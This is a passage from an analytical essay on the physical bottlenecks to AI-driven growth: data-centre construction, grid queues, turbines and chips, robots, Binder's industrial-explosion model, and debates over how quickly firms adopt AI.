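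All three sites took much less time than the worked example. One reason is that their owners opened them in stages instead of waiting for the last building. Another is that the count starts late, since some of what the builders needed already existed when they cleared the land, such as a building at Colossus 2 and a 200 MW substation at Abilene that dates from 2022. The same is true of the most famous record, the first Colossus. SpaceXAI's predecessor xAI finished it in 122 days, when a typical project of that size takes about two years, but according to BOND, an investment firm, it did so inside a former Electrolux factory. Reusing a building saves time, but only a limited number of empty factories have room for 100,000 chips.

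The builders of Colossus 2 and Abilene also generated power on site to avoid waiting for the grid. For Colossus 2, xAI put gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get them approved sooner. Texas approved a 360 MW gas plant for the Abilene site six days after the developer, Crusoe, applied, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Crusoe then built the first two data halls in a year, with thousands of people working around the clock.

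This speed was expensive. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost at $19.2 billion per gigawatt including the gas plants, compared with a typical $9–11 billion for a data centre without chips or its own power plant. Abilene also went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of trouble with power and cooling equipment. Still, generating power on site can be faster, at least for a company that can get the turbines. Colossus 2 passed 910 MW in about 16 months with the help of its turbines, while New Carlisle, which uses the grid, took 25 months to reach that level. Cleanview doubts that on-site power is faster because New Carlisle reached a gigawatt before Abilene, but New Carlisle also started earlier.

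### Grid queues and the Texas pause

Most projects need a grid connection. A new power plant has to request one, and the grid operator then studies how the plant would affect the rest of the network. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2025) found that the typical American plant completed in 2024 took 55 months from request to operation, up from 36 months in 2015 and 22 in 2008. In the laboratory's 2026 figures, as summarised by the American Public Power Association, the wait exceeds five years.

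Studies and negotiation seem to take up more than half of this wait, since the median time from a request to a signed agreement was well over three years in 2025. A grid study is largely a simulation of power flows, which AI could plausibly run and check much faster. Fewer hopeless applications would also shorten the wait. By the end of 2025, only 13% of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020 was running, and they had withdrawn 75%, often after engineers had spent time on it. Grid operators have begun to remove such projects. Wilson (2026), in *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW*, counts 460 GW removed from the queues of seven operators between 2023 and 2026.

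Rules and local conditions also have a large effect on how long projects take. Projects that reached construction in 2025 had waited an average of 2.9 years in Texas and over seven years in California and New York, according to Enverus' *2026 ISO Dynamics and Market Trends*. Building with steel and concrete takes no longer in California, so most of that gap must come from how the states plan their grids, how crowded those grids are and what permission builders need.

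Large users of electricity wait in a separate queue. *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill*, from the advocacy group Life:Powered, says that requests in Texas exceed 474 GW, about five times the Texas grid's record demand, and that about 90% come from data centres. It also cites estimates of 3.4 GW of data centres operating in the state, 4.7 GW under construction and nearly 29 GW planned. These total less than a tenth of what data-centre developers have requested, so the queue is a poor guide to how much will be built.

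On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in this queue and paused new connections. As a result, the grid operator, ERCOT, delayed its first group review of requests, Walton (2026) reported in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*. In September Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres. Scripps News reported in *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* that an automated system kept approving some permits, so the regulator switched off electronic filing and made developers apply on paper.

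The regulator resumed reviewing permits in November, after Abbott lost his bid for re-election. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium when she takes office. As of 3 December, ERCOT planned to finish the audit on 10 December and present it a week later, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT had sent developers more than 250 questions about topics such as water use and tax breaks, and 95% of projects had answered. AI could read all the answers within an hour, but the pause came from a dispute over who should bear the costs of data centres, and faster analysis may not help Texans settle it any sooner.

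### Turbines, transformers and chips

A company with every permit in hand still needs equipment, and factory capacity usually limits how much it can get. GE Vernova, one of three main makers of large gas turbines, had a backlog of 116 GW in mid-2026, up from 100 GW three months before, and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). It expected to have at least 130 GW under contract by the end of the year, with average prices per kilowatt nearly 50% higher than in 2025 (ServerNews, *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*).

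Cleanview says gas turbine makers have chosen not to expand much despite high prices, after losing money when a boom in gas power collapsed in the early 2000s. AI could help them design a new production line, but the line would pay off only if customers were still buying turbines in the late 2030s. Purchase guarantees from customers or governments would shorten the queue for turbines more than a better design would.

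Buyers have looked for substitutes in the meantime. Crusoe bought turbines derived from jet engines, and another OpenAI partner ordered more than 670 piston engines to produce 2.58 GW. More intelligence should help find workarounds like these, but they have limits. Lead times for the jet-engine turbines grew quickly once other developers had the same idea.

Chipmaking adds a physical process that nobody has found a way to speed up. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026), the programmer and hardware maker George Hotz points out that a chip takes three months to make, with people barely involved, because a factory has to build it up layer by layer. Parts sent by sea from China take another three weeks. His point is strong for revisions, because an engineer who has to make a chip to discover a flaw gets about four attempts a year, compared with 240 a day for the software fix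 described earlier.

Processing time has less effect on how much a factory produces. If a factory starts 10,000 silicon wafers every week and each takes three months, it finishes 10,000 every week after the first three months. Shortening the process would not raise that weekly output. To produce more, the owner needs more machines or another factory. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years, largely because the key machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and that a new leading-edge factory takes four to five years.

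Memory chips became scarce in late 2025 for this reason. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor. Micron, one of three main suppliers, has said this memory uses about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory. As suppliers moved production over to it, ordinary memory ran short and its price rose sharply. In December 2025, Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so it could serve larger customers. That decision could give those customers more memory much sooner than a new factory could, but it would leave less for consumers.

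Epoch AI combines these waits into a rule of thumb: each tenfold increase in the computing power a company owns adds about a year to lead times. Under this rule, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, rather than around 2030 as past growth would suggest. So far, the largest data centres have been built at the fast end of Epoch AI's estimate of two to three years. The longest wait in the rule, for new chip factories, has not yet been tested in the same way.

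### Workers and wet concrete

The AI companies can outbid other builders for electricians, but that mostly moves electricians from one site to another. In Jones's model of research, described earlier, the gains from AI are much larger if the workers it frees can move to the tasks that remain. An electrician's apprenticeship in the United States usually takes four to five years, so an office worker who loses their job in 2027 may not be qualified before 2031. AI could shorten the training or guide less experienced workers through a job by video, though a mistake with high-voltage equipment can kill someone. Builders can also assemble whole electrical rooms in a factory, where the same crew repeats the same job, and robots might one day do more of the work.

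The time concrete takes to harden explains little of the delay in construction, although it is the usual example of a physical limit. Engineers normally judge concrete's strength after 28 days, but it has most of that strength after a week, and builders carry on with other work while it hardens. They can also have beams and walls cast elsewhere before the site is ready. The waits that add years to a project are mostly for equipment, permission or people, and in principle somebody could decide to shorten each of those.

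### Equipment that lasts for decades

An invention has to be far better than existing equipment before owners will scrap equipment that still works. An existing gas plant might cost $30 to run for each megawatt-hour of electricity it produces. Suppose AI designs a plant that costs only $15 to run, plus $25 to pay for its construction, for a total of $40. Anyone who needs another plant will choose the new design. But the owner of the old plant will keep it, because the money spent on building it is gone either way and running it is $10 cheaper than replacing it.

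If owners do wait until equipment wears out, its lifetime determines how quickly better equipment replaces it. Large transformers often last about 40 years. If their ages are evenly spread, one in forty needs replacing each year, so after ten years only a quarter would be of a new and better kind, even if nobody bought the old kind again. If the total number also grew by 2% a year, about 38% would be of the new kind after ten years.

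Limited production capacity can delay replacement even when everyone wants the new product. Americans own roughly 290 million cars and trucks and buy about 16 million new ones a year. If AI designed a perfect electric car tomorrow and every owner wanted one, making enough of them would take about 18 years at that rate. Some improvements avoid this delay because they change only the control software. A carmaker can update the braking software in a million cars overnight, but better brakes would have to be manufactured and fitted to each car.

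### Warships, bombers and solar panels

American production during the Second World War gives good reason to doubt that construction has to be slow. Factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, doubling output each year on average. The first Liberty ships, a type of cargo vessel, took around eight months each to build, but later ones averaged about six weeks. One shipyard assembled the *Robert E. Peary* in under five days in November 1942, though this was a publicity stunt and workers had prepared large sections beforehand.

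Standardisation accounted for much of the speed. Shipyards built more than 2,700 Liberty ships to nearly the same plan, adapted from a British design, and welded them from sections instead of riveting them plate by plate. The planners chose an old-fashioned steam engine because modern turbines were scarce and the navy needed them, much as Crusoe later settled for jet engines. Shipbuilders discovered some of the risks only after many of the welded hulls had cracked and a few ships had broken in two.

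The government also spent on a scale that no AI company can match. At its peak, the war took about 40% of American output. The same share today would be more than $12 trillion a year. Epoch AI puts the cost of the first 946 MW of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion, so that sum would pay for over 300 sites of that size. Washington paid for many of the factories itself and promised to buy what they made, which removed the risk that worries turbine makers now. It stopped the production of civilian cars in February 1942, freeing factories and steel. The mobilization also started with about one worker in seven unemployed, a labour reserve the United States doesn't have today.

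Even so, new factories took time to work properly. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in the spring of 1941 and finished its first complete bomber there in the autumn of 1942. The plant didn't reach its target of about one bomber an hour until 1944. Labour shortages and constant design changes caused so many problems that people called it "Will It Run". A capable AI might have caught many of the production mistakes in advance and saved part of those three years, but it would have been less help in finding housing for tens of thousands of workers.

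China's solar boom is the best recent peacetime example of fast construction. The country added about 277 GW of solar capacity in 2024. Because the sun doesn't always shine, that capacity produces roughly as much electricity over a year as 40 GW of plants running constantly. Solar suits fast construction because the panels are nearly identical, crews can learn to install them quickly, and a half-finished solar farm can already supply power. Local governments helped with land, and state banks lent at low interest rates. Manufacturers had built far more factories than the world needed, which kept panels plentiful but lost the manufacturers billions.

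The pace of solar construction also depended partly on policy. China planned to end guaranteed prices for new solar projects on 1 June 2025, so developers hurried to connect theirs before then. They added about 93 GW in May, some of which they had presumably built earlier, and about 14 GW in June.

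## Robots and industry that can expand without human labour

The American factories that expanded quickly during the Second World War needed people to run them. Robots could remove that limit. If they could do every job in a factory, including making robots and building more factories, companies could manufacture new workers. Physical production could then grow rapidly as machines built more machines without human labour, which is called an industrial explosion. Estimates of how often production would double range from every few years to every few days, and all are based on robots far better than those on sale now.

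### What robots can do in late 2026

Factories around the world use about 5 million industrial robots, mostly arms that repeat one task, such as welding, painting or lifting. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), their number grew by 9% in 2025, when factories installed more than 600,000 new ones. At that rate, the number would double in eight years. According to ABC Color's *Cinco millones de robots funcionan actualmente en fábricas de todo el mundo* (2026), the federation expects annual installations to rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, which is growth of about 7 or 8% a year.

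Humanoid robots have two arms and a roughly human shape, and their makers hope to sell them for varied work that would cost too much to program step by step. They are still rare, but shipments are growing quickly. Chinese companies shipped 14,400 in 2025, about 80% of the world total, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) reports that the research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026 and expects over 50,000 for the year. A rival firm counted 19,100 for the same six months but expects about 60,000 for the year, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026).

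Few of these robots do factory work. In the first half of the year, 33.6% went to entertainment, 27% to research and producing data, 19% to guiding visitors, 12.8% to manufacturing and 4.9% to logistics, according to Counterpoint figures in El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). That is about 2,800 robots for factories worldwide. Carmakers that test humanoids typically use fewer than ten, according to DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile*. In December, Counterpoint still described the use of humanoids in factories and warehouses as proof of concept, though it expects clearer growth there in early 2027 (IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026)).

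Price probably isn't keeping humanoid robots out of factories. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, notes that the Chinese manufacturer Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500 and that Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. He calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. If today's robots could replace workers this way, factories would be buying them by the million.

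Current robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but a factory also needs them to succeed nearly every time. If packing a product takes 20 movements and a robot gets each one right 99% of the time, it packs only about 82% of products correctly, and somebody has to deal with about 180 failures in every thousand. At 99.9% per movement, there would be about 20 failures. Better hands may help. AgiLink, a company spun off from the robot maker AgiBot, has built more than 15,000 dexterous hands and now offers one that can sense touch over its whole surface, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026). These are the maker's claims, and they give little indication of how often the hands drop things.

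Robots also lack training data. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but hardly anyone had recorded the forces and finger movements needed to tighten a bolt. Companies now pay people to steer robots through such tasks. If all the robots that Counterpoint lists under research and data recorded eight hours a day, they would collect about 17 million hours a year. A person would need roughly 750 million hours to read the 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words) that Meta used to train Llama 3 in 2024. An hour of movement isn't equivalent to an hour of reading, but the gap helps explain why robots lag behind chatbots. The gap should narrow as more robots go to work, because each can record what it does.

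### From remote work to physical work

Binder argues that an AI system able to do every remote job could also control a robot. Some remote jobs, such as mechanical engineering and animation, require spatial reasoning and an understanding of how objects move, and he thinks a system with those skills could operate machinery. He also thinks existing robot hardware is good enough. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and surgeons have used such arms to operate on patients. People with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers with no sense of touch, can farm and weld.

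These examples are good evidence that crude hands can do skilled work under good control. They are weaker evidence about AI, because the operators had all spent a lifetime using a body. An engineer can design a gearbox without being able to feel when a bolt is about to strip its thread, and AI might master the first skill long before the second. Binder also says that remote operation has been worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present. That may be because it is slower than working by hand, but slowness alone wouldn't defeat his argument. A $30,000 robot that took ten times as long as a person would still pay for itself in little more than a year.

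If steering a robot from a distance counts as a remote job, the premise is true almost by definition, at least for the tasks a human operator can do that way. The dispute is then about when such AI will exist. If AI first masters only the jobs people do at a keyboard, it could take over the work of robotics engineers, design better robot hands and write the software that trains robots in simulation. It would still have to test the results on real machines, which takes time. So months or years could well pass between AI that can do office work and AI that can run a factory floor, even if the first leads to the second.

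### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), which they call a rough research note, describes how an industrial explosion might unfold. In the first stage, people still do the physical work but AI tells them how. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise them as they worked, and AI could also plan the work of whole factories. They guess that individual workers would become about twice as productive and that better organisation would triple output. They add another doubling because office workers who lost their jobs would move into manual work. Multiplying these gives a twelvefold increase in physical output, which they round to tenfold.

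The factor of three looks too high. It comes from comparing the best firms with the average firm. The best firms presumably employ some of the best workers, so multiplying this factor by the first counts part of the gain twice. Binder uses a lower figure in the third part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant that outperforms nine in ten others gets about 50% more output than the average plant from the same inputs, and only about a third of such differences comes from things AI could improve, such as management. That would make the factor about 1.2 and the total increase nearly fivefold. Even this assumes that there would be enough tools and materials for twice as many manual workers.

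In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, and factories can make all their own components, including more robots. The factories would reproduce the whole system together, so no single robot has to copy itself. For example, one factory might make motors and another the machines that wind them. Davidson and Hadshar used two methods to estimate that the number of robots could then double in about a year.

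Davidson and Hadshar first estimate how quickly factories could produce their own value in new equipment. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines. (The note prints both figures in billions, but they must be trillions, since all private equipment and structures in the United States are worth about $27 trillion in the official data Binder uses.) Dividing $5.4 trillion by $2.6 trillion a year gives 2.1 years. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that AI management would make factories two to four times as productive, which reduces the time to between six months and a year.

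The 2.1 years is a payback time. New machines can start producing before the whole stock has been copied, so with constant reinvestment the stock would double in 2.1 × ln 2, or about 1.4 years, before counting any gain from AI. But the estimate leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that factories depend on. If manufacturers had to reproduce all $27 trillion of private equipment and structures, payback would take more than ten years. The true figure lies in between, because a machine economy would need power stations but few shopping centres. Manufacturing value also includes food and medicines, and a food factory can't easily switch to making lathes.

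The second estimate is of how long a single robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to one or two years, mainly because new robot factories would be expensive to build quickly. They then shorten it to about a year, because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price.

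The weak point of this method is the wage, because a worker is worth $40,000 a year in an economy that has enough machines, materials and customers for everyone in it. If robots multiplied faster than the machines and materials they work with, each extra robot would add less. Binder's six-week payback has the same weakness. It shows that robots would be a good investment, but not how fast industry could grow around them. Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this method, and at one point they conclude that the first doublings would probably take "a few years". The number of industrial robots has recently taken about six or seven years to double, so even that would be a large acceleration.

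### Doubling in days or weeks

Later doublings could be faster because manufacturers usually find cheaper methods as they produce more. Davidson and Hadshar collect estimates of this effect from many industries and conclude that the number of robots would have to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. Suppose it takes three doublings, which is the figure for the economy as a whole. If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each and the following three take three months each. The number of robots would grow 512-fold in just over five years. If this pattern continued, the number would become infinite within six years, so the pattern must end before then.

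Davidson and Hadshar use living things to estimate how fast machines could copy themselves. Some bacteria double within hours, but they are too simple to build an economy. Fruit flies have brains, and their numbers can double in days in ideal conditions. Rats take about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore suggest a limit of days or weeks for self-copying machines, which by then might be very small and include molecular manufacturing. Small things are generally quicker to build. An engineer commenting on Binder's series made a rough estimate for a machine shop that copies itself, and found that shrinking everything to a fifth of its normal size sped up doubling more than any other single change. This helped bring his estimated doubling time down to about five weeks.

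Fruit flies and rats show that something complicated enough to have a brain can copy itself quickly. But they start from fruit and grain, which are already made of the molecules they need, whereas a factory has to start from ore and sand. Flies also make only more flies, while a machine economy must produce trucks, chips and power cables.

Davidson and Hadshar also check whether growth would reach physical limits first. About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the earth. If robots were as efficient as the human body, which uses about 100 watts, 5% of that sunlight could power 100 trillion of them, a billion times the number of humanoids built by early 2025. That would allow 30 doublings, many more than it would take to shorten the doubling time to days at the learning rates above. But this requires those learning rates to hold over a billionfold increase, and for every kind of equipment. If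 lathes or chip factories improved more slowly than robots, they would slow the growth of everything else.

### Binder's calculation

To find out how much of the other equipment a machine economy would need, Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this approach in the 1930s. The US government's 2017 tables cover 402 industries, and companion data record the machines and buildings each industry uses. Binder applies a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to these data to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if robots and AI did all the work.

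A made-up economy with two industries shows how this works. Its factories contain 60 machines, and the power stations that supply their electricity contain another 40. The factories produce 100 machines a year, but they use up 20 of these as parts, and another ten replace machines that wear out. That leaves 70 new machines a year for expansion. If 60% of them go to factories and 40% to power stations, both industries grow at 70% a year. With continuous reinvestment, the economy doubles in ln 2 / 0.7, or about 0.99 years.

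Now suppose that the power stations need 80 machines instead of 40. The economy then consists of 140 machines and 14 wear out each year, which leaves 66 for expansion. Growth falls to 47% a year and doubling takes almost 18 months, even though the factories are as good as before. With hundreds of industries, the same reasoning becomes

$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx$$

where $x$ lists the output of every industry. $Ax$ is what the industries use up in production, $Dx$ replaces what wears out, and $Bx$ is all the equipment and buildings they need. The maximum growth rate is the value of $g$ at which nothing is left over.

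The next table, from the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds another cost in each row. The first column of results uses plants' 2017 operating hours. The second has plants running day and night, with normal stops for maintenance.

| Cost added | Doubling time, hours as in 2017 | Doubling time, day and night |
|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 14 months | 10 months |
| Robots and computing | 15 months | 11 months |
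| Costlier mining and energy | 16 months | 12 months |
| Construction delays | 18 months | 14 months |
| Consumption of about half the surplus | 36 months | 26 months |

The cost of robots and computing has little effect on how fast such an economy doubles, because they would be a small part of it. If both cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the economy would double in about 18 months instead of 11, with plants running day and night. But his estimate of the computing an AI worker needs could be off by much more than a factor of ten, since the plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. He acknowledges that costs a thousand times higher could slow growth a lot, but expects costs to fall quickly.

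In his later article, Binder says that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. The table's figure of 26 months is longer, presumably because it includes construction delays and costlier resources. Data from other rich countries give doubling times similar to the American ones, averaging 1.3 years when labour is free and the other costs are left out. The economists Trammell and Korinek reach a compatible conclusion from growth theory, which is that automating production without automating research would greatly raise the growth rate, because machines could then copy themselves.

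The method has worked fairly well over short periods. In 1945 Leontief used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. But an economy that doubles every year would soon be very different from the one described in the 2017 tables. The tables also describe production methods that companies chose when wages were high and interest rates low.

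In the third part of his series, Binder estimates what would happen if companies adapted their methods to cheap robot labour, using only existing or past technology. They could do without offices, build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and even return to methods from 1947, when a steel mill employed more people but needed less machinery. Together, these changes might reduce the doubling time to between four and eight months. Binder is confident that offices would become unnecessary but less sure about the other savings. His main estimate holds methods fixed at those of 2017, so it probably underestimates the speed of growth, provided that full automation works at all.

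### Getting there from today's economy

The one-year doubling applies to an economy that already makes mostly machines, metal and buildings, which the American economy does not. Machinery is 1.1% of American output but would be 17% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, and primary metals would rise from 0.6% to almost 7%. Machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts, are a particular problem because factories need them to make more machine tools.

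The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this transition while keeping people's consumption at today's level. Binder uses electricity and other utilities as his main measure, because everything needs energy and power stations take a lot of equipment to build. In the model, utilities take 4.3 years to double if plants keep their present hours and 2.4 years if they run day and night. Realistic construction delays raise the 2.4 years to about four. The second doubling takes about two more years, because by then the economy is making the goods it needs to expand.

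The time the economy takes to double for the first time doesn't depend very strongly on how much people invest. In a simpler version of the model, where investors set up a separate robot economy and reinvest everything it makes, investing 13% of national output each year doubles the economy in about five years, while investing 0.1% doubles it in about twelve.

In Binder's model, more than 20 million robots are at work by about the fourth year. Humanoid shipments roughly tripled in 2026, to over 50,000. If they tripled every year for another four years, manufacturers would ship about 6 million in that time, so the model requires even faster growth. But many of its robots would be self-driving excavators or arms on wheels, which existing vehicle and machinery factories might be able to make.

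The model also assumes that investors have perfect foresight. Its planner expands the machine-tool industry at once because it knows that demand will keep growing. Real companies have to guess, and gas turbine makers have been wary of expanding despite their backlog. Binder leaves such backlogs out of his calculation of the maximum growth rate, arguing that they reflect the length of the queue and not the time it takes to build a turbine. That is reasonable for an economy that already has enough turbine factories, but during the transition customers would still have to wait in the queue. In the third part, he also assumes that AI eliminates all delays from permits and paperwork.

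Chips could be another bottleneck. In the discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader thinks it very plausible that chip production would limit growth, perhaps by the fourth doubling if not the first, because the industry is complex and has long lead times. Binder replies that chips would be a small share of all equipment and that companies could make up for long lead times by building more capacity. But he admits that he hasn't looked at chips in detail and that his tables might obscure the problem by grouping chips into a larger industry. Only one company makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, so I expect an average over all electronics to understate the difficulty.

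### Energy, metals and heat

No economy can grow faster than its energy supply for long, and it takes energy to build the equipment that produces energy. The energy payback time is how long a solar panel or power station has to run before it has produced as much energy as went into making it. If the payback time is $P$ years and producers use all the energy to build more of the same equipment, then

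$$g \le \frac{1}{P} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{doubling time} \ge P\ln 2$$

A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day has an energy payback time of ten days, so a supply of such panels, using only their own energy, could double in about a week at best. Large solar farms with today's silicon panels have a payback time of about a year, so they could double in a little over eight months at best. Smarter robots could not shorten these times, because the limit applies even if energy is the only constraint.

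But better panels could lower it. Most of the material in a silicon panel is there to help it survive decades outdoors, but if the economy doubles every few months, a panel that lasts a year is good enough. Binder has sketched a solar system made of thin plastic film and very thin light-absorbing layers, with batteries for the night and a 1,000 km power line. It would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. After adding the energy needed for the factories and the time to build them, he estimates that the system could double in 16 days at the fastest. The design depends on materials that nobody has yet produced at scale, and one part of its batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. It also covers only energy. Robots and chips have much longer supply chains, and Binder doesn't know whether they could multiply as quickly.

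Most metals would probably last for several doublings. Mining is only about 1% of American output, so it could become far more expensive without slowing growth much. Copper would be the hardest common metal to supply. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so an economy with ten times as much equipment would need about ten times as much copper as has been mined so far. Miners would have to turn to ore with about 0.15% copper instead of today's 0.5%, close to the point where extraction becomes vastly harder. Manufacturers could replace much of the copper with aluminium, which is far more plentiful and already carries most long-distance power.

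Oil would run short sooner. Binder estimates that building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last longer, but burning that much of it would be disastrous for the climate. With solar or nuclear power at the costs expected for 2030, the doubling time rises from 11 months to around 17 or 18 months. The solar figure is probably optimistic because it includes only four hours of battery storage, which a reader called far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. He writes in a later article that doubling without fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one.

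Heat is a more distant limit. People now use about 20 trillion watts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. That is about 0.04 watts per square metre of the earth's surface. A hundredfold increase, to 4 watts per square metre, would have about the same warming effect as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. An economy that ran on nuclear power and doubled its energy use every year would reach that level in less than seven years. Solar power could go further, because most of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. Heat therefore can't prevent the first few doublings, but it makes decades of yearly doubling on earth impossible.

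### Whether an industrial explosion is likely

Robots might be unable to do some tasks. Binder argues that this would matter less than people think, because workers who lost their jobs to automation could do them. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran out, and he expects the remaining tasks to have been automated by then. But some of those workers would need years of training first. The argument also depends heavily on the share of tasks left to people. If it were one in four, production could only quadruple, which is two doublings instead of more than four.

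Another reader of Binder's series argued that as long as people are in control, the economy can only grow as fast as people want more things, and people don't buy a new car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so there is room for growth before demand becomes a limit. Beyond that point, sustained doubling would need some other purpose. Binder thinks competition would provide one, because after about two years a country that reinvested all its output would produce twice as much as an initially equal rival that reinvested half. That seems plausible for states that fear each other, but it is a political prediction that can't be confirmed from the input-output tables.

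Governments could also refuse to allow the build-out. Binder expects regulation to slow it but not stop it, because factories would move to places that allowed them and the countries that refused would fall behind. Governments are already intervening for other reasons. In July 2026 the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoid and four-legged robots on security grounds, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* (2026). The ban may slow the spread of robots in America, but it won't stop Chinese factories from using them, which fits Binder's argument.

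Someone who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. This is fair, because the calculation assumes AI has already automated all production. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments for growth above 30% a year, concludes that high confidence in such growth is unwarranted, partly because predicting it means applying economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has seen them work.

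Binder responds that economists who predict slow growth are predicting that full automation won't happen, which is a claim about technology rather than economics. He is right that their forecasts and his can't both be right in a fully automated economy. But automation could stop at three quarters of the work, or take decades to reach the last quarter. Production might then quadruple over many years, with annual growth far below the rates in his tables.

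## How firms and professions take up a new technology

Binder's calculation starts from an economy that AI has already automated, but firms would have to make many separate decisions to reach that point. A law firm can subscribe to an AI model in ten minutes, then may spend years working out which tasks to give it, who should check the results and how to bill clients for work that used to take hours. Estimates of how long this process takes differ by decades, even among people who agree about how capable AI will become.

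### Four stages with their own speed limits

An invention is a new method, such as a better way to train a language model. An application is a product that uses the method, such as a coding agent. Adoption happens when a person or firm starts using the product. Diffusion is the spread of a working technology through firms, professions and households, including the changes they make to get its full benefit.

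Narayanan and Kapoor apply these ideas to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean AI's effects will be small. The next table follows Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, which divide diffusion into early adoption and later adaptation.

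| Stage | Example in software | What limits its speed | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Better language models | Researchers crowd around the same ideas | Benchmarks |
| Application | A coding agent | Models can do things they can't yet do reliably | Trials of work with and without the product |
| Early adoption | People build simple apps with it | Learning, worries about safety | Surveys |
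| Adaptation | Software made for each team | Changing organisations, laws and habits | Economic statistics |

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They start from the premise that AI helps or harms people only when somebody uses it, so a better model in a laboratory changes little by itself. Each stage between invention and widespread use has its own speed limit, and faster progress at one stage doesn't remove the limits on the others. Slow use also holds back invention, because AI has to learn much of what it needs for real work by doing that work. The limits are tightest where errors are costly, because people test each version before they let it do more. Most of these limits come from people, organisations and laws, and AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

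*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is the fullest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor and quotes much of their evidence about serious errors. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as which defendants will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also cite a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The sepsis tool is good evidence that caution can be justified, but the review is weaker evidence, since the old methods may have survived simply because newer ones were hardly any better at predicting behavior.

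Better AI could weaken the argument if it helped people learn, reorganise and test faster. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their argument would apply even if progress in AI methods could speed up without limit. Narayanan was more guarded in his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, where he called the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one that recursive self-improvement might cause. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

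He didn't say how large a jump would count as a discontinuity, and the question is becoming more pressing. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 blog post by an OpenAI employee, Anthropic has told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. That definition covers progress in AI, and a hospital could still take as long as before to change its procedures.

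### What electric motors did for factories

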